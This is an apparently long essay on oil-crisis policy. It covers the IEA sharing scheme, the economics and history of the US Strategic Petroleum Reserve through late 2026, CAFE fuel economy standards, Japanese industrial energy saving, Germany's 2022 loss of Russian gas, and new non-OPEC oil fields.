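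The economists Douglas Bohi and Michael Toman assessed the agency in Resources' *International planning for future oil crises*, written in the mid-1980s. They valued it as a place where members could reassure one another, but doubted that its sharing plan would send oil anywhere the market would not. They also thought the plan did some harm, because it seemed to have blocked work on a better one.

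The debate over the price of shared oil shows why they were skeptical. The agency's early rules favored long-term contract prices over spot prices, which were likely to be higher in a crisis. Oil companies pointed out that nobody would willingly send oil to a country that paid less than other buyers. In 1983 the agency agreed that the price should reflect all types of market transactions. But a country willing to pay the market price can usually buy oil without a treaty. Sharing at market prices therefore helps mainly when sellers refuse to deal with a country at any price, or when the market has stopped working.

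Sharing would also have been slow. It could take 24 days to start, after which the agency would reallocate oil in monthly cycles, and tankers could take weeks more to deliver it. After a trial run in 1980, the GAO doubted that the system would work in a real emergency, although the US Energy Department thought the trial showed that it would.

Another problem was that the international companies controlled less of the oil than before. OPEC governments' direct sales to consuming countries rose from 2.4 million barrels a day in 1973 to 13 million in 1979. Alm (1981) thought that special deals between governments cast serious doubt on the sharing agreement, and he preferred letting the market distribute scarce oil and giving consumers rebates. But the deals also weakened the case for relying on the market. In 1973 a few large companies had protected the Netherlands by rerouting oil they controlled,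 whereas a future target might find more of the world's oil already promised to particular governments.

Keohane is probably right that the agency made cooperation easier, but in 1979 that was not enough to stop members from bidding up the price. The critics are right about most ordinary shortages, in which higher prices would move oil faster than a committee could. Their argument is weaker for an embargo that buyers cannot get around through the market. The treaty was written mainly for that case, which did not arise in either crisis.

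### Countries outside the agency

Only OECD members can join the treaty, so China and India cannot be full members. This matters much more than it did in 1974. The agency's members once accounted for about three-quarters of world oil demand, but their share later fell below half, according to an IEA review of its members' emergency plans. The IEA's *Oil Supply Security* (2007) describes how China and India were building their own emergency stocks and how the agency was sharing information with them.

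Countries outside the agency benefit when its members release stocks, because the world price falls for them too. They have no duty to release oil, and they can buy more while members are cutting back. But the treaty does not protect them, so if a supplier embargoed India, no member would have to send it oil.

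## The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve and the economics of stockpiles

On December 22, 1975, President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a government stockpile of crude oil. The Act let the government store up to 1 billion barrels and required it to buy at least 500 million by the end of 1982. In August 1982 the reserve held only about 270 million. It reached 727 million in 2009 but had fallen back to 270 million by late November 2026.

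### Salt caverns on the Gulf Coast

The oil is stored in salt caverns under the coasts of Texas and Louisiana. According to *Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, an Energy Department history, the Gulf of Mexico coast has more than 500 salt domes, close to many of the country's refineries, pipelines and tanker terminals. Engineers make a cavern by pumping water into a dome to dissolve the salt, then replace the brine with oil. To get the oil out, they pump water into the bottom of the cavern, which pushes the lighter oil up.

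Storing oil this way is cheap compared with buying it. *Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1977) cites a 1974 government estimate of about $1 a barrel to build the storage and less than one cent a barrel a year to run it. The government has paid an average of $29.70 a barrel for the oil, according to CNN's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve Fast Facts*. At that price, 727 million barrels would cost about $21.6 billion, not counting construction, interest or inflation.

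Pumps and pipelines limit how fast the government can withdraw oil from the reserve. *The Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (Behrens, 2007) puts the maximum at 4.3 million barrels a day for up to 90 days, after which the rate declines. According to Tandon in *The Role and Limits of Strategic Oil Reserves*, the oil reaches the market about two weeks after the government authorizes a release.

A full reserve could have made up for the production cuts of 1973–74, which reduced world supply by about 4.2 million barrels a day in the worst month and, by Adelman's estimate, by 340 million barrels in all. But the producers might have kept their cuts going longer if they had known how much oil the United States had stored.

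### The reserve in 1979

The government began filling the caverns in July 1977. *The U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (Eaton and Eckstein, 1984) gives the amount in storage at the end of each year and the country's daily oil use.

| End of year | Oil in the reserve, million barrels | Days of US oil use |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 7 | 0.4 |
| 1978 | 67 | 3.6 |
| 1979 | 91 | 4.9 |
| 1980 | 108 | 6.3 |
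| 1981 | 230 | 14.3 |

The reserve was therefore almost useless when Iran's exports collapsed in December 1978. The IEA expected a shortfall of about 2 million barrels a day in 1979, which the whole reserve could have covered for about a month. Engineers had also run into technical problems in the early years, and some feared they would not be able to pump the oil back out.

The Carter administration responded to the crisis by postponing purchases, because buying in a tight market would have raised the price further. Purchases fell from 162,000 barrels a day in 1978 to 44,000 in 1980. The delay was reasonable, but it shows why stockpiles are hard to build. Voters and politicians care most about emergency oil during a shortage, which is the worst time to buy it. In 1980 Congress ordered the president to add at least 100,000 barrels a day, and the reserve more than doubled in 1981. It was not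 full until December 27, 2009, according to the Department of Energy's *SPR Quick Facts*.

### What a release is worth

A release lowers the price of all the oil a country buys, including oil from other sources. Suppose the world uses 60 million barrels a day at $30 a barrel, and a disruption removes 4 percent of the supply. If the short-run price elasticity of demand is −0.1, the price rises to about $45. If one country then releases 600,000 barrels a day from its reserve, the shortfall shrinks to 3 percent and the price falls to about $41.

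If that country imports 6 million barrels a day, the lower price saves its buyers about $27 million a day, or $44 for each barrel released. The government also makes about $11 on each barrel if it paid $30 for it. The country therefore gains about $55 for each barrel released.

The main cost of holding oil is the money it ties up. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a $30 barrel costs $1.50 a year to hold, far more than the upkeep of a salt cavern. Storing a barrel is worthwhile if the yearly chance of a disruption, multiplied by the gain from releasing the barrel, is more than $1.50. The country in this example should store oil if that chance is at least 3 percent. For a private company, which would earn only the $11, the chance would have to be about 14 percent.

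The basic economic argument for a government stockpile is that companies have good reason to store oil for a crisis but ignore the savings their sales would bring to everyone else. The argument is weaker for a country that imports little oil, because its own producers lose most of what its buyers save.

### Why companies may store too little

Companies have even less reason to store oil if they expect the government to cap its price in a crisis. Eaton and Eckstein describe a model by Brian Wright and Jeffrey Williams in which companies store too little oil even if they only think price controls are possible. Nichols and Zeckhauser add that companies may fear a special tax on their profits. American oil companies had particular reason to worry, since the government controlled oil prices from 1971 to 1981.

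A government stockpile can also discourage companies from keeping their own stocks, because they expect a government release to lower the price they could sell at.

| What happens in a disruption | Price | Gain per stored barrel | Yearly chance of disruption at which storage pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company sells, government does nothing | $45 | $15 | 10% |
| Company sells, government also releases oil | $41 | $11 | 14% |
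| Company sells under a price ceiling | $35 | $5 | 30% |
| Government releases oil, counting the savings of the country's buyers | $41 | $55 | 3% |

In a comment published with Eaton and Eckstein's chapter, the economist John Whalley describes two extremes. If companies reduce their own stocks by as much as the government adds, the reserve achieves nothing and the country pays for moving and storing the oil. At the other extreme, companies may not reduce their stocks at all, because they cannot be sure of getting any government oil in a crisis.

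American stocks in the reserve's early years suggest that the true effect was closer to the second extreme. Between the end of 1977 and the end of 1981, the reserve grew by 223 million barrels. By Eaton and Eckstein's figures, all other US oil stocks fell by only 51 million, and a 13 percent drop in oil use probably caused some of that fall. But four years of unusual prices are not much evidence. *Inventory Optimization in the U.S. Petroleum Industry* (1986), which used a model of the world oil market, also found that companies would not absorb a government release by adding to their own stocks.

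Companies still have to guess what the government will do. In *Consequences of Discretion in the Formation of Commodities Policy*, McLaren (1995) models a government that decides whether to act based partly on how much companies have stored, while the companies decide how much to store by predicting what the government will do. A published rule for releases would make the government easier to predict, but less free to respond to an unusual crisis.

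### Why one country's stockpile helps the others

Oil is fungible, so a release lowers the price for importers everywhere. In the example, if other countries together import 18 million barrels a day, they save about $80 million a day without having stored any oil. The country that released the oil gets only a quarter of the total saving.

Each importer therefore has an incentive to let others store oil. Nichols and Zeckhauser compare a single importing country with two equal ones that each decide how much to store. The two together store less than 60 percent as much as the single country would. As the number of importers grows, the total shrinks further, and beyond a certain number none stores any oil.

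An alliance can solve part of the problem, but countries that stay outside it benefit proportionately more than its members. Members also have more reason to leave as the alliance grows, because those that remain will store more oil. This gives some support to Donald Hodel's complaint that American releases were partly a gift to US allies. It is also a good argument for the IEA's rule that each member must hold stocks equal to 90 days of imports.

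Hogan (1983), in *Oil Stockpiling: Help Thy Neighbor*, considers a large inventory the most effective emergency tool available to importers, "Saudi benevolence apart". The United States imported so much oil that it could gain from storing it even if other countries did nothing.

### Using a stockpile to lower a cartel's price

This section has so far treated the disruption as bad luck. Nichols and Zeckhauser instead consider a cartel that sets its price each year to maximize profit, and show that an importer can use a stockpile to change that price.

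In their simplest model there are two periods, and oil costs nothing to produce or store. In each period, consumers buy

C = K − ap,

where p is the price, K is the amount they would use if oil were free, and a is how much their use falls when the price rises by one unit. Without a stockpile, the cartel earns most by charging K/2a in both periods. If K is 100 and a is 1, the price is 50 and consumers buy 50 units.

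Now suppose the importing government buys S units in the first period and releases them in the second. The cartel can then sell only K − ap − S in the second period, so its best price falls to (K − S)/2a. Each unit in the stockpile lowers that price by half a unit. The government knows this when it decides how much to buy, and the cartel knows it when it sets the first price. Nichols and Zeckhauser work backward from the last decision to the first. With an interest rate of 5 percent, the result is:

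| | Each period, no stockpile | First period, with stockpile | Second period, with stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 50 | 51.7 | 36.2 |
| Consumers use | 50 | 48.3 | 63.8 |
| Stockpile buys (+) or releases (−) | 0 | +27.6 | −27.6 |
| Cartel sells | 50 | 75.9 | 36.2 |

The government buys oil at 51.7 and sells it at 36.2, which no private company would do. But consumers gain so much from the low price in the second period that the importing country is 7.7 percent better off, even after paying for the government's loss. The cartel's revenue also rises, by 6 percent, because it sells so much more in the first period. When Nichols and Zeckhauser extend the model to ten periods, using numbers loosely based on OPEC in 1975, the importer's gain rises to about 23 percent and the cartel's to about 12 percent.

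Eaton and Eckstein show that these gains depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The importer can end up worse off than if it had no stockpile when the cartel and the government make their decisions at the same time, or when the cartel cares less about extra income as it gets richer. In these cases the cartel expects the government to buy oil, and it raises the first price by more than the lower second price can make up for. Buying is still the government's best choice once the cartel has set the first price. The government would do better if it could credibly promise never to store oil, but the cartel would have no reason to believe it.

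Both models are useful mainly as a warning that suppliers will respond to a stockpile. Whalley objects that economists should judge the reserve as insurance against another embargo, because Congress created it for that purpose and not to bargain over the price of oil. He is mostly right, although some of the reserve's supporters also had prices in mind. Senator Henry Jackson said in 1982 that it would give the United States "greater credibility" in dealing with oil prices.

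### Deterring an embargo or a production cut

A stockpile may also discourage a supplier from cutting off oil. Crawford, Sobel and Takahashi (1984), in *Bargaining, Strategic Reserves, and International Trade in Exhaustible Resources*, treat the price of oil as partly the result of bargaining, where an importer's ability to withstand an embargo affects the terms it gets. If so, a reserve can pay for itself even if its oil is never released. Bergstrom, Loury and Persson (1985), in *Embargo Threats and the Management of Emergency Reserves*, examine how to manage a stockpile under the threat of an embargo.

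Ahn (2007), *The U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve and Cartel Deterrence*, gives the most detailed version of the deterrence argument. Ahn models a contest between OPEC and the United States that repeats indefinitely. In each period, OPEC can cut output to raise the price, and the United States can release oil to lower it. If OPEC cuts output, the United States releases oil in the next period, which reduces OPEC's profits. OPEC won't cut output if it expects to lose more from the release than it gains from the cut.

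The threat works only while there is oil in the reserve. OPEC knows roughly how many times the United States can respond before the reserve is empty, after which OPEC can keep its output low for good. The reserve therefore has to be large enough that OPEC would lose more by holding out until then than it could hope to gain. It also has to grow as American oil use grows, or OPEC can wait. Ahn calculates that a reserve of feasible size could do this.

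In this model, the United States is itself tempted to release oil when OPEC has done nothing, because lower prices are always welcome. American governments have not resisted this temptation very well. Congress has ordered the sale of more than 250 million barrels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, and some of these sales were meant to reduce the budget deficit.

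The Oil & Gas Journal's *Strategic Stocks Weaken Threat of Oil Export Cuts* makes a simpler argument, comparing the reserve, which then held 690 million barrels, with the exports of two countries that had hinted at cuts. Iran exported 2.7 million barrels a day and Venezuela 2 million, so the reserve could have replaced Iran's exports for more than eight months or Venezuela's for more than eleven. The article argues that the reserve could outlast even a joint stoppage, because neither government could do without the revenue for that long. This is slightly overstated, since the two countries together exported 4.7 million barrels a day and the reserve could supply at most 4.4 million.

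A large reserve would probably discourage a government from stopping all its exports, since the government would lose all its oil income. But the Arab producers earned more after their partial cut in 1973 than before it. To deter a cut like that, releases from the reserve have to keep the price from rising enough to make up for the lost sales. Ahn's model allows for this, but it assumes that OPEC acts as one and mainly wants money. King Faisal also had political reasons for cutting off the United States, which a stockpile would have affected less.

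### The releases of 1991 to 2022

The government used very little of the reserve in its first emergencies. Energy Factbook's *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026) gives the sales of 1991 and 2005, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2017) gives the sale of 2011. The figure for 2022 comes from the Department of Energy, as quoted in Rigzone's *How Full Is the USA Strategic Petroleum Reserve?*

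| Year | Occasion | Oil released, million barrels |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Gulf War | about 17 |
| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | about 11 |
| 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 30.6 |
| 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 180 |

The 2022 release was about three times as large as the other three combined. The 1991 sale amounted to less than a third of one day's world oil output, even at the 1974 level, so it cannot have affected the price much except by calming buyers.

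The effects of these releases are hard to measure. Governments release oil when prices are already rising or likely to rise, so a simple comparison would make releases seem to raise prices. News about the crisis moves prices at the same time, as it did in January 1991, when the sale began along with the war.

The elasticity formula gives a rough upper limit for the price effect of the 2022 release. Spread over six months, 180 million barrels is about 1 million barrels a day, or 1 percent of the roughly 100 million the world used. At an elasticity of −0.1, that would make the price about 9 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and at −0.2 about 5 percent lower. The effect lasts only as long as the release, and it was probably smaller than these estimates because other producers pump a little less when the price falls and traders know the government may later buy the oil back.

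A release may help more if buyers are hoarding. *Inventory Optimization in the U.S. Petroleum Industry* reports that economists attributed much of the price rise in two of the three previous oil shocks to companies stockpiling in the hope of profit. In its model, a government release slightly discourages this stockpiling. The government holds only a small part of all American stocks, so what companies do with theirs can matter more than the release.

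### The case for abolishing the reserve

Some economists think the United States should sell the oil and close the reserve. In Eaton and Eckstein's model, when all buyers and sellers take the price as given, companies store the right amount of oil without any help, even when future supply is uncertain. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Strategic Petroleum Reserve and the Fallacies of “Embargo” Thinking* (2020) also questions whether companies store too little. If they do so because they fear price controls, the obvious remedy is to stop imposing them.

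The reserve is also expensive for something the government has rarely used. In a deliberately simple 1984 estimate, Whalley calculated that storing 750 million barrels at $30 each and never using them would cost the country about $20 billion. He thought the main threat to supply had probably passed, and for the next few decades he was largely right. The United States also came to depend less on foreign oil. According to the Congressional Research Service, the reserve had 139 days of cover by 2017, well above the IEA's requirement.

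George Horwich and David Weimer, who otherwise favored leaving oil to the market, had already answered the first of these arguments in *Next Oil Shock* in 1984. They argued that a government would let the market work in a crisis only if it had made "substantial government preparations" beforehand. Without a reserve, they thought, voters would demand price controls and rationing, as they had in 1973, and politicians would probably give in. They wanted the government to fill the reserve faster and plan in advance so that it could use the oil in time.

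This reply is persuasive because no president can promise that a later one will never control prices. Companies know this, so they will store less than they otherwise would. Even if price controls were impossible, companies would still ignore the savings their stocks bring to other buyers. That argument has weakened as American imports have fallen, but it still has some force for importers as a group.

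Datta and Singh (2024), in *Reimagining the SPR*, defend the reserve on different grounds. They agree that physical shortages are no longer a problem for the United States and think the IEA's 90-day guideline is out of date. But volatile prices still do damage, so they want the government to use the reserve to steady them. Their plan would make use of the reserve between emergencies. It would also require officials to judge when oil is cheap or expensive, and if they had just sold oil to bring prices down, the reserve might be low when an embargo came.

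### The reserve in late 2026

The reserve held 413 million barrels in December 2025, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *China, US and Japan hold most strategic oil inventories in 2025*. By then the government had replaced part of the oil it sold in 2022. In February 2026 the reserve held 15.6 percent more than two years earlier, according to Rigzone, although the contracts the government awarded in November 2025 were for only 1 million barrels. In March 2026 the government agreed to release 172 million barrels as part of the IEA's response to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, according to the EIA, the government's energy statistics agency.

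By November 27, 2026, the reserve was down to 270.5 million barrels, according to Raw Story's *Trump drains emergency stockpile as experts shoot down his 'for nothing' fix* (2026). That is 38 percent of its 714-million-barrel capacity and just above the record low of August 1982, when the government was still filling it. The oil would last about two months at the maximum withdrawal rate, and it could no longer replace the 340 million barrels the world lost in 1973–74. Years of use may also have made that rate harder to reach. S&P Global's *US strategic oil reserve falls to lowest level since 1983* (2026) cites a GAO report that the equipment is under strain.

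The government has released some of the oil through exchanges, in which a company borrows crude and later returns it with some extra barrels. When companies return the oil, they refill part of the reserve without a new purchase. On September 29, 2026, the latest announcement on the Department of Energy's *Learn more about Refilling the Strategic Petroleum Reserve (SPR)* page was that the department was continuing its releases. Filling the remaining space would take about 444 million barrels, or about twelve years at the minimum rate of 100,000 barrels a day that Congress set in 1980.

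## Fuel economy and lower oil use

The law that created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve in December 1975 also set Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards for new American cars. The average new car's fuel economy had fallen from 15.9 miles per gallon in the 1965 model year to 13.0 in 1973, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vehicle Fuel Economy and Greenhouse Gas Standards* (2019). The standards aimed to double that figure by 1985.

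### How the standards worked

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-163* (1975) set the first fuel economy standards for cars at 18.0 miles per gallon in 1978, 19.0 in 1979 and 20.0 in 1980, rising to 27.5 in 1985. It left the standards for 1981 through 1984 to the Secretary of Transportation, who had to choose the highest feasible level. The Secretary could also change the 1985 standard, but either house of Congress could block a change that raised it above 27.5 or lowered it below 26.0.

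Each standard applied to a manufacturer's average, so a company could keep selling large cars if it also sold enough small ones. The Environmental Protection Agency calculated the average as

fleet average = total number of cars ÷ (n₁/m₁ + n₂/m₂ + ...),

where n is the number of cars of one model and m is that model's miles per gallon. Suppose a company makes 100,000 cars that get 20 miles per gallon and 100,000 that get 40. The ordinary average is 30. But over 10,000 miles, a car of the first kind burns 500 gallons and one of the second kind burns 250. Together they travel 20,000 miles on 750 gallons, or 26.7 miles per gallon, so the company misses the 1985 target. To meet it, about 55 percent of its cars would have to be the economical kind.

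The agency counted a company's domestic and imported cars as two separate fleets, so an American manufacturer could not make up for its large cars by importing small ones. A company that missed the standard owed $5 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon it fell short. A shortfall of one mile per gallon on a million cars would cost $50 million.

Manufacturers nearly reached the target. DieselNet's *USA* puts the average for new cars at 13.6 miles per gallon in 1974 and 27.0 in 1985. Then the price of oil collapsed, and the Transportation Department lowered the standard for 1986 to 26.0, the lowest it could go without Congress. The standard had returned to 27.5 by 1990 and stayed there until 2011.

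### Standards or prices

Gasoline became much more expensive in 1973–74 and again in 1979–80, so many buyers would have wanted more economical cars even without a law. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, points out that the standards have risen only when gasoline prices were also rising, which makes the effects of standards and prices hard to separate.

Greene (1990), in *CAFE or Price?*, tried to separate them statistically. David Greene, a transport researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, assumed that a manufacturer loses money if its cars miss the standard, and also if they are more or less economical than buyers want at the current price of gasoline. In its simplest form, the manufacturer's loss is

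a(m − s)² + b(m − d)²,

where m is the average miles per gallon of its cars, s is the standard, d is what buyers want, and a and b measure how costly each kind of miss is. The loss is smallest when

m = (as + bd) ÷ (a + b),

which is a weighted average of the standard and buyers' demand. Greene estimated the relative importance of the two from 15 sets of manufacturers' data for 1978 to 1989. The standards significantly constrained many manufacturers and were "perhaps twice as important" as gasoline prices.

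In *Why CAFE Worked*, a later paper for the Energy Department, Greene (1997) adds that companies whose cars were already well above the standard responded only weakly to gasoline prices. In the long run, a 1 percent rise in the price raised their miles per gallon by about 0.2 percent. At that rate, even doubling the price would improve fuel economy by only about 15 percent. These figures may understate how much Detroit would have responded, because companies that already made small cars had less room to improve.

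The economist Robert Crandall and his colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion in 1986. They calculated that higher fuel prices alone explained essentially all of the improvement between 1970 and 1983. They also argued that the standards could not have had much effect on car design before the 1979 or 1980 model year. The early figures partly support them, since new cars averaged 19.9 miles per gallon in 1978, when the law required only 18.0. Greene replies that his statistical test found no sign that the standards mattered less before 1983 than after. Manufacturers plan their models years ahead, so in 1978 they may already have been working toward 27.5 miles per gallon.

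Buyers of light trucks paid the same price for gasoline as car buyers, but the government set looser fuel-economy standards for trucks. Between 1975 and 1983, the average American-made car lost 1,070 pounds, about 24 percent of its weight, while the average light truck lost only 250 pounds, or 6 percent. Some truck buyers needed a heavy vehicle, so the standards do not account for the whole difference. But new cars also did not go back to using more fuel after the price of oil fell by about half in 1986, and they still averaged 28.5 miles per gallon in 1996.

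Higher gasoline prices probably caused most of the improvement in fuel economy at first. The fuel economy standards mattered more in the 1980s, and they preserved most of the gains when gasoline became cheap.

According to Greene, a law was needed because buyers had little to gain overall from more economical cars, which also cost more to build. Using the car industry's own cost data, he found that an improvement of up to about 5 miles per gallon changed a buyer's net gain by less than $100 over the life of the car. Few people would choose a car for that, and a manufacturer would take a large risk by redesigning all its models for those few. But the country as a whole gained from using less oil.

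### Cheaper driving and more driving

A more fuel-efficient car makes each mile cheaper, so people drive more. This rebound effect cancels part of the fuel saving. Greene's review of the research puts the elasticity of driving with respect to fuel cost per mile at about −0.1 in the short run and −0.2 in the long run. If a car uses 20 percent less fuel per mile, its owner eventually drives it about 5 percent farther, and fuel use falls by about 16 percent instead of 20. Some estimates are larger. One study based on a single year of survey data found about −0.4, but Greene objects that it ignored the age of the cars, and people drive old cars less.

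Americans also shifted toward light trucks, which rose from 19 percent of sales in 1975 to 41 percent in 1996, when they averaged only 20.5 miles per gallon. Without that shift, new vehicles in 1996 would have averaged about 1.9 miles per gallon more. Minivans and sport-utility vehicles might have become popular anyway, but the looser standards for trucks made it easier for manufacturers to sell them.

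### Why the savings took so long

People can cut their driving almost immediately. In January 1974, Dutch gasoline use was about 20 percent below normal, with the same cars on the road. More efficient cars save fuel much more slowly, because most drivers keep the car they have. A car built in 1980 had an expected life of about 12 years, according to Greene's figures.

Suppose all cars last 12 years, the same number are sold each year, and every new car suddenly uses half as much fuel per mile. If people drive as much as before, fuel use falls like this:

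| Time since the change | Share of cars replaced | Fall in fuel use |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3% | 2% |
| 1 year | 8% | 4% |
| 3 years | 25% | 13% |
| 6 years | 50% | 25% |
| 12 years | 100% | 50% |

The embargo of the United States lasted about five months. Fuel savings from fuel economy standards took much longer because the standards rose gradually. Cars and light trucks on American roads averaged 13.1 miles per gallon in 1975 and 19.7 in 1995. Over that period, Americans drove 80 percent more miles but used only 20 percent more fuel.

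Greene estimates that the improvement in fuel economy was saving 45 billion gallons a year by 1995, after allowing for the rebound effect. That is about 2.9 million barrels a day, more than the fall in world oil output between September 1973 and January 1974. Not all of the saving was due to the standards. Unlike a stockpile, the saving does not run out. Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer (2011) similarly point out that if high gasoline prices lead people to buy more economical cars, the effect on fuel use lasts for the life of those cars.

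### Energy saving in Japanese industry

Factories used much more of Japan's energy than cars did, so the Japanese government concentrated on industry. A 1978 law helped companies close surplus plants in struggling industries such as aluminum, ammonia and synthetic fibers. The Energy Conservation Law of 1979 required large factories to appoint an energy manager, record their energy use and follow official guidelines on matters such as waste heat.

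By the late 1980s, Japanese manufacturers were using roughly 40 percent less energy per unit of output than in 1973. Companies were already saving energy before the 1979 law because high prices gave them enough reason to. Steelmakers, for example, began casting steel in one continuous process instead of cooling it into ingots and reheating them.

Some of the improvement came from changes in what Japan produced. Smelting aluminum takes a lot of electricity, and Japanese smelters got most of theirs from oil. They produced about 1.2 million tons of aluminum in 1977 and less than 100,000 tons ten years later, while manufacturers bought the metal abroad. This cut Japan's oil use, but other countries used energy to make the aluminum it imported, so the world saved less than Japan's figures suggest.

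### Oil use per unit of output

The world produced about 57.9 million barrels of oil a day in September 1973 and used about 100 million in 2022. Over the same period, its economic output roughly quadrupled, from about $22 trillion to about $90 trillion a year in 2015 prices. Oil use per $1,000 of output therefore fell by nearly 60 percent, from just under one barrel to about 0.4 barrels.

A given rise in the oil price does less harm now than in 1973. An increase of $50 a barrel, in 2015 prices, would have cost buyers the equivalent of nearly 5 percent of world output in 1973 but about 2 percent in 2022. Oil exporters receive that money, so only importers lose by it.

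However, using less oil does not make a shortage less likely to raise the price, and may make the rise larger. Power companies have replaced most of their oil with other fuels, so a larger share of oil now goes into cars, trucks and aircraft, which cannot switch quickly. If this changed the short-run price elasticity of demand from −0.1 to −0.05, a 5 percent shortfall would raise the price by 180 percent instead of 70 percent. That would cancel the benefit of using 60 percent less oil per unit of output. Nobody knows whether the elasticity has changed that much, but lower oil use protects better against a given price rise than against a given loss of supply.

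### Germany without Russian gas

The embargo of 1973–74 was a poor test of how well an economy can manage without a fuel at short notice, because the producers soon eased their cuts. Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 was a better one. The country bought about 55 percent of its gas from Russia and had no terminal where ships could deliver liquefied gas. After Russia invaded Ukraine that February, Germans argued about what a sudden cut-off would do. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy. Studies paid for by unions and business groups predicted that output would fall by 6 to 12 percent. *What if?*, by Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, predicted a fall of 0.5 to 3 percent.

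The forecasts differed largely because of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily businesses can replace gas with something else. Two of the economists behind the low forecast later looked back on the debate with a colleague. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, describe a simple economy in which gas makes up 1 percent of all inputs and the supply of gas falls by 20 percent. Their formula gives these losses:

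| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in total output |
|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 20% |
| 0.02 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0.2% |

If substitution is impossible, a fifth of the country's workers and machines are idle. Even slight flexibility prevents most of the loss. But in the table, an elasticity of 0.02 instead of 0.05 is enough to turn the low forecast into the high one, and nobody could measure the elasticity well in advance.

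Russia cut gas deliveries sharply in June 2022, and flows through the main pipeline to Germany stopped at the end of August. Moll and colleagues compare gas use from July 2022 to March 2023 with the average for the same months of 2019 to 2021. The last column gives the savings that Bachmann's group described in August 2022 as a way to get through the winter.

| | Normal use, terawatt-hours | Use in 2022–23 | Actual fall | Fall described in August 2022 |
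|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 373 | 276 | 26% | 26% |
| Households and small businesses | 339 | 281 | 17% | 16% |
| Power stations | 87 | 85 | 2% | 45% |
| Total | 799 | 642 | 20% | 25% |

Germany's output nevertheless grew by almost 2 percent in 2022, then shrank by about 0.4 and 0.1 percent in the two winter quarters. Production in energy-heavy industries such as chemicals and glass fell by nearly 20 percent, but the rest of industry hardly suffered, partly because it could import what those industries no longer made. BASF made less ammonia in Germany and imported it from its plants abroad, much as Japanese manufacturers had done with aluminum.

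Tom Krebs, an economist whose 2022 study for the German trade union federation warned of losses of up to 12 percent, thinks this account understates the crisis. Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany and the Design of a Resilient Energy System*, finds that a year after the invasion, output was 4.3 percent and real wages 3.4 percent below pre-invasion forecasts. He also argues that Germany avoided the worst case partly through luck. Geerolf (2023), in *The "Baqaee-Farhi Approach" and a Russian Gas Embargo*, contends that the method behind the low forecast was strongly biased toward finding small effects.

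Krebs is right that growth in 2022 is weak evidence by itself, because the economy was expected to grow strongly anyway. But his 4.3 percent figure includes all the war's effects on Germany, such as uncertainty and the central bank's response. The loss from the gas cut-off alone was probably smaller, and certainly much less than 12 percent. Both Krebs and Moll's group were judging their own earlier forecasts, so neither is neutral.

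Mild weather explains little of the saving. Moll and colleagues calculate that 2022 was slightly warmer than the long-term trend would suggest, which accounts for 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours that Germany saved that year, or about 13 percent. Power stations saved much less gas than expected because repairs at French nuclear plants and a drought that reduced hydroelectric power forced them to keep burning it.

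Government policy also helped. Many other European countries capped the price of gas, but Germany instead paid each household part of the extra cost, based on its past use. If a household normally used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year and its price rose from 5 to 25 cents, the government paid the difference between 25 and 12 cents on 80 percent of its past use, or €1,040. Since the payment did not depend on current use, the household still saved the full 25 cents for every kilowatt-hour it did not use. Under a 12-cent cap, it would have saved only 12 cents. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, calls good policy "key" to the outcome, because the low forecasts assumed that prices would keep giving people a reason to save. Krebs and Weber (2024), in *Can Price Controls be Optimal?*, disagree, arguing that governments should be ready to control prices in such a crisis because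 failing to do so can cause large economic and political harm.

The most serious objection is that Germany could buy gas from others. The lost Russian gas equaled 41 percent of normal consumption, and extra imports replaced 34 percentage points of that. Nearly half of the extra gas came from Norway, and much of the rest was liquefied gas from the United States and Qatar, delivered through neighboring countries' terminals. European buyers had to pay extremely high prices to outbid other markets for those cargoes. Without the extra imports, the 20 percent that Germany saved would have covered only about half of the loss.

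## New oil fields, nuclear power and OPEC's loss of market share

Germany replaced most of its lost Russian gas within months because other countries already had gas to sell. Oil importers had no such alternative in 1973. To depend less on the Arab producers, they needed new oil fields and power stations, most of which took four to ten years to start producing. By 1985, new supplies and lower oil use had cut OPEC's output to about half its September 1973 level.

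### Alaska, the North Sea and Mexico

Most of the new oil came from three regions.

| | Main fields and year of discovery | First oil | Output in 1973, million barrels a day | Output in 1985, million barrels a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | Prudhoe Bay, 1968 | 1977 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| North Sea, Norway | Ekofisk, 1969 | 1971 | almost none | 0.8 |
| North Sea, Britain | Forties, 1970; Brent, 1971 | 1975; 1976 | almost none | 2.5 |
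| Mexico | Cantarell, 1976 | 1979 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

Oil companies had found most of these fields before the embargo. In 1969 they ordered the pipe for an 800-mile pipeline from Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's northern coast, to an ice-free port in the south. Environmental lawsuits and Native land claims then delayed construction for years. Both houses of Congress had voted for the pipeline by August 1973, two months before the war, and President Nixon signed the final act on November 16. The embargo probably sped up the final approval, but Congress would very likely have approved the pipeline without it.

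The embargo had even less to do with the development of North Sea oil. Ekofisk was already producing, and the British knew in 1973 that their oil would start to arrive in 1975, according to Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* (2025). Mexico's Cantarell was the only field in the table that had not yet been discovered when the embargo began, and Mexico's state oil company had already made important onshore discoveries in 1972.

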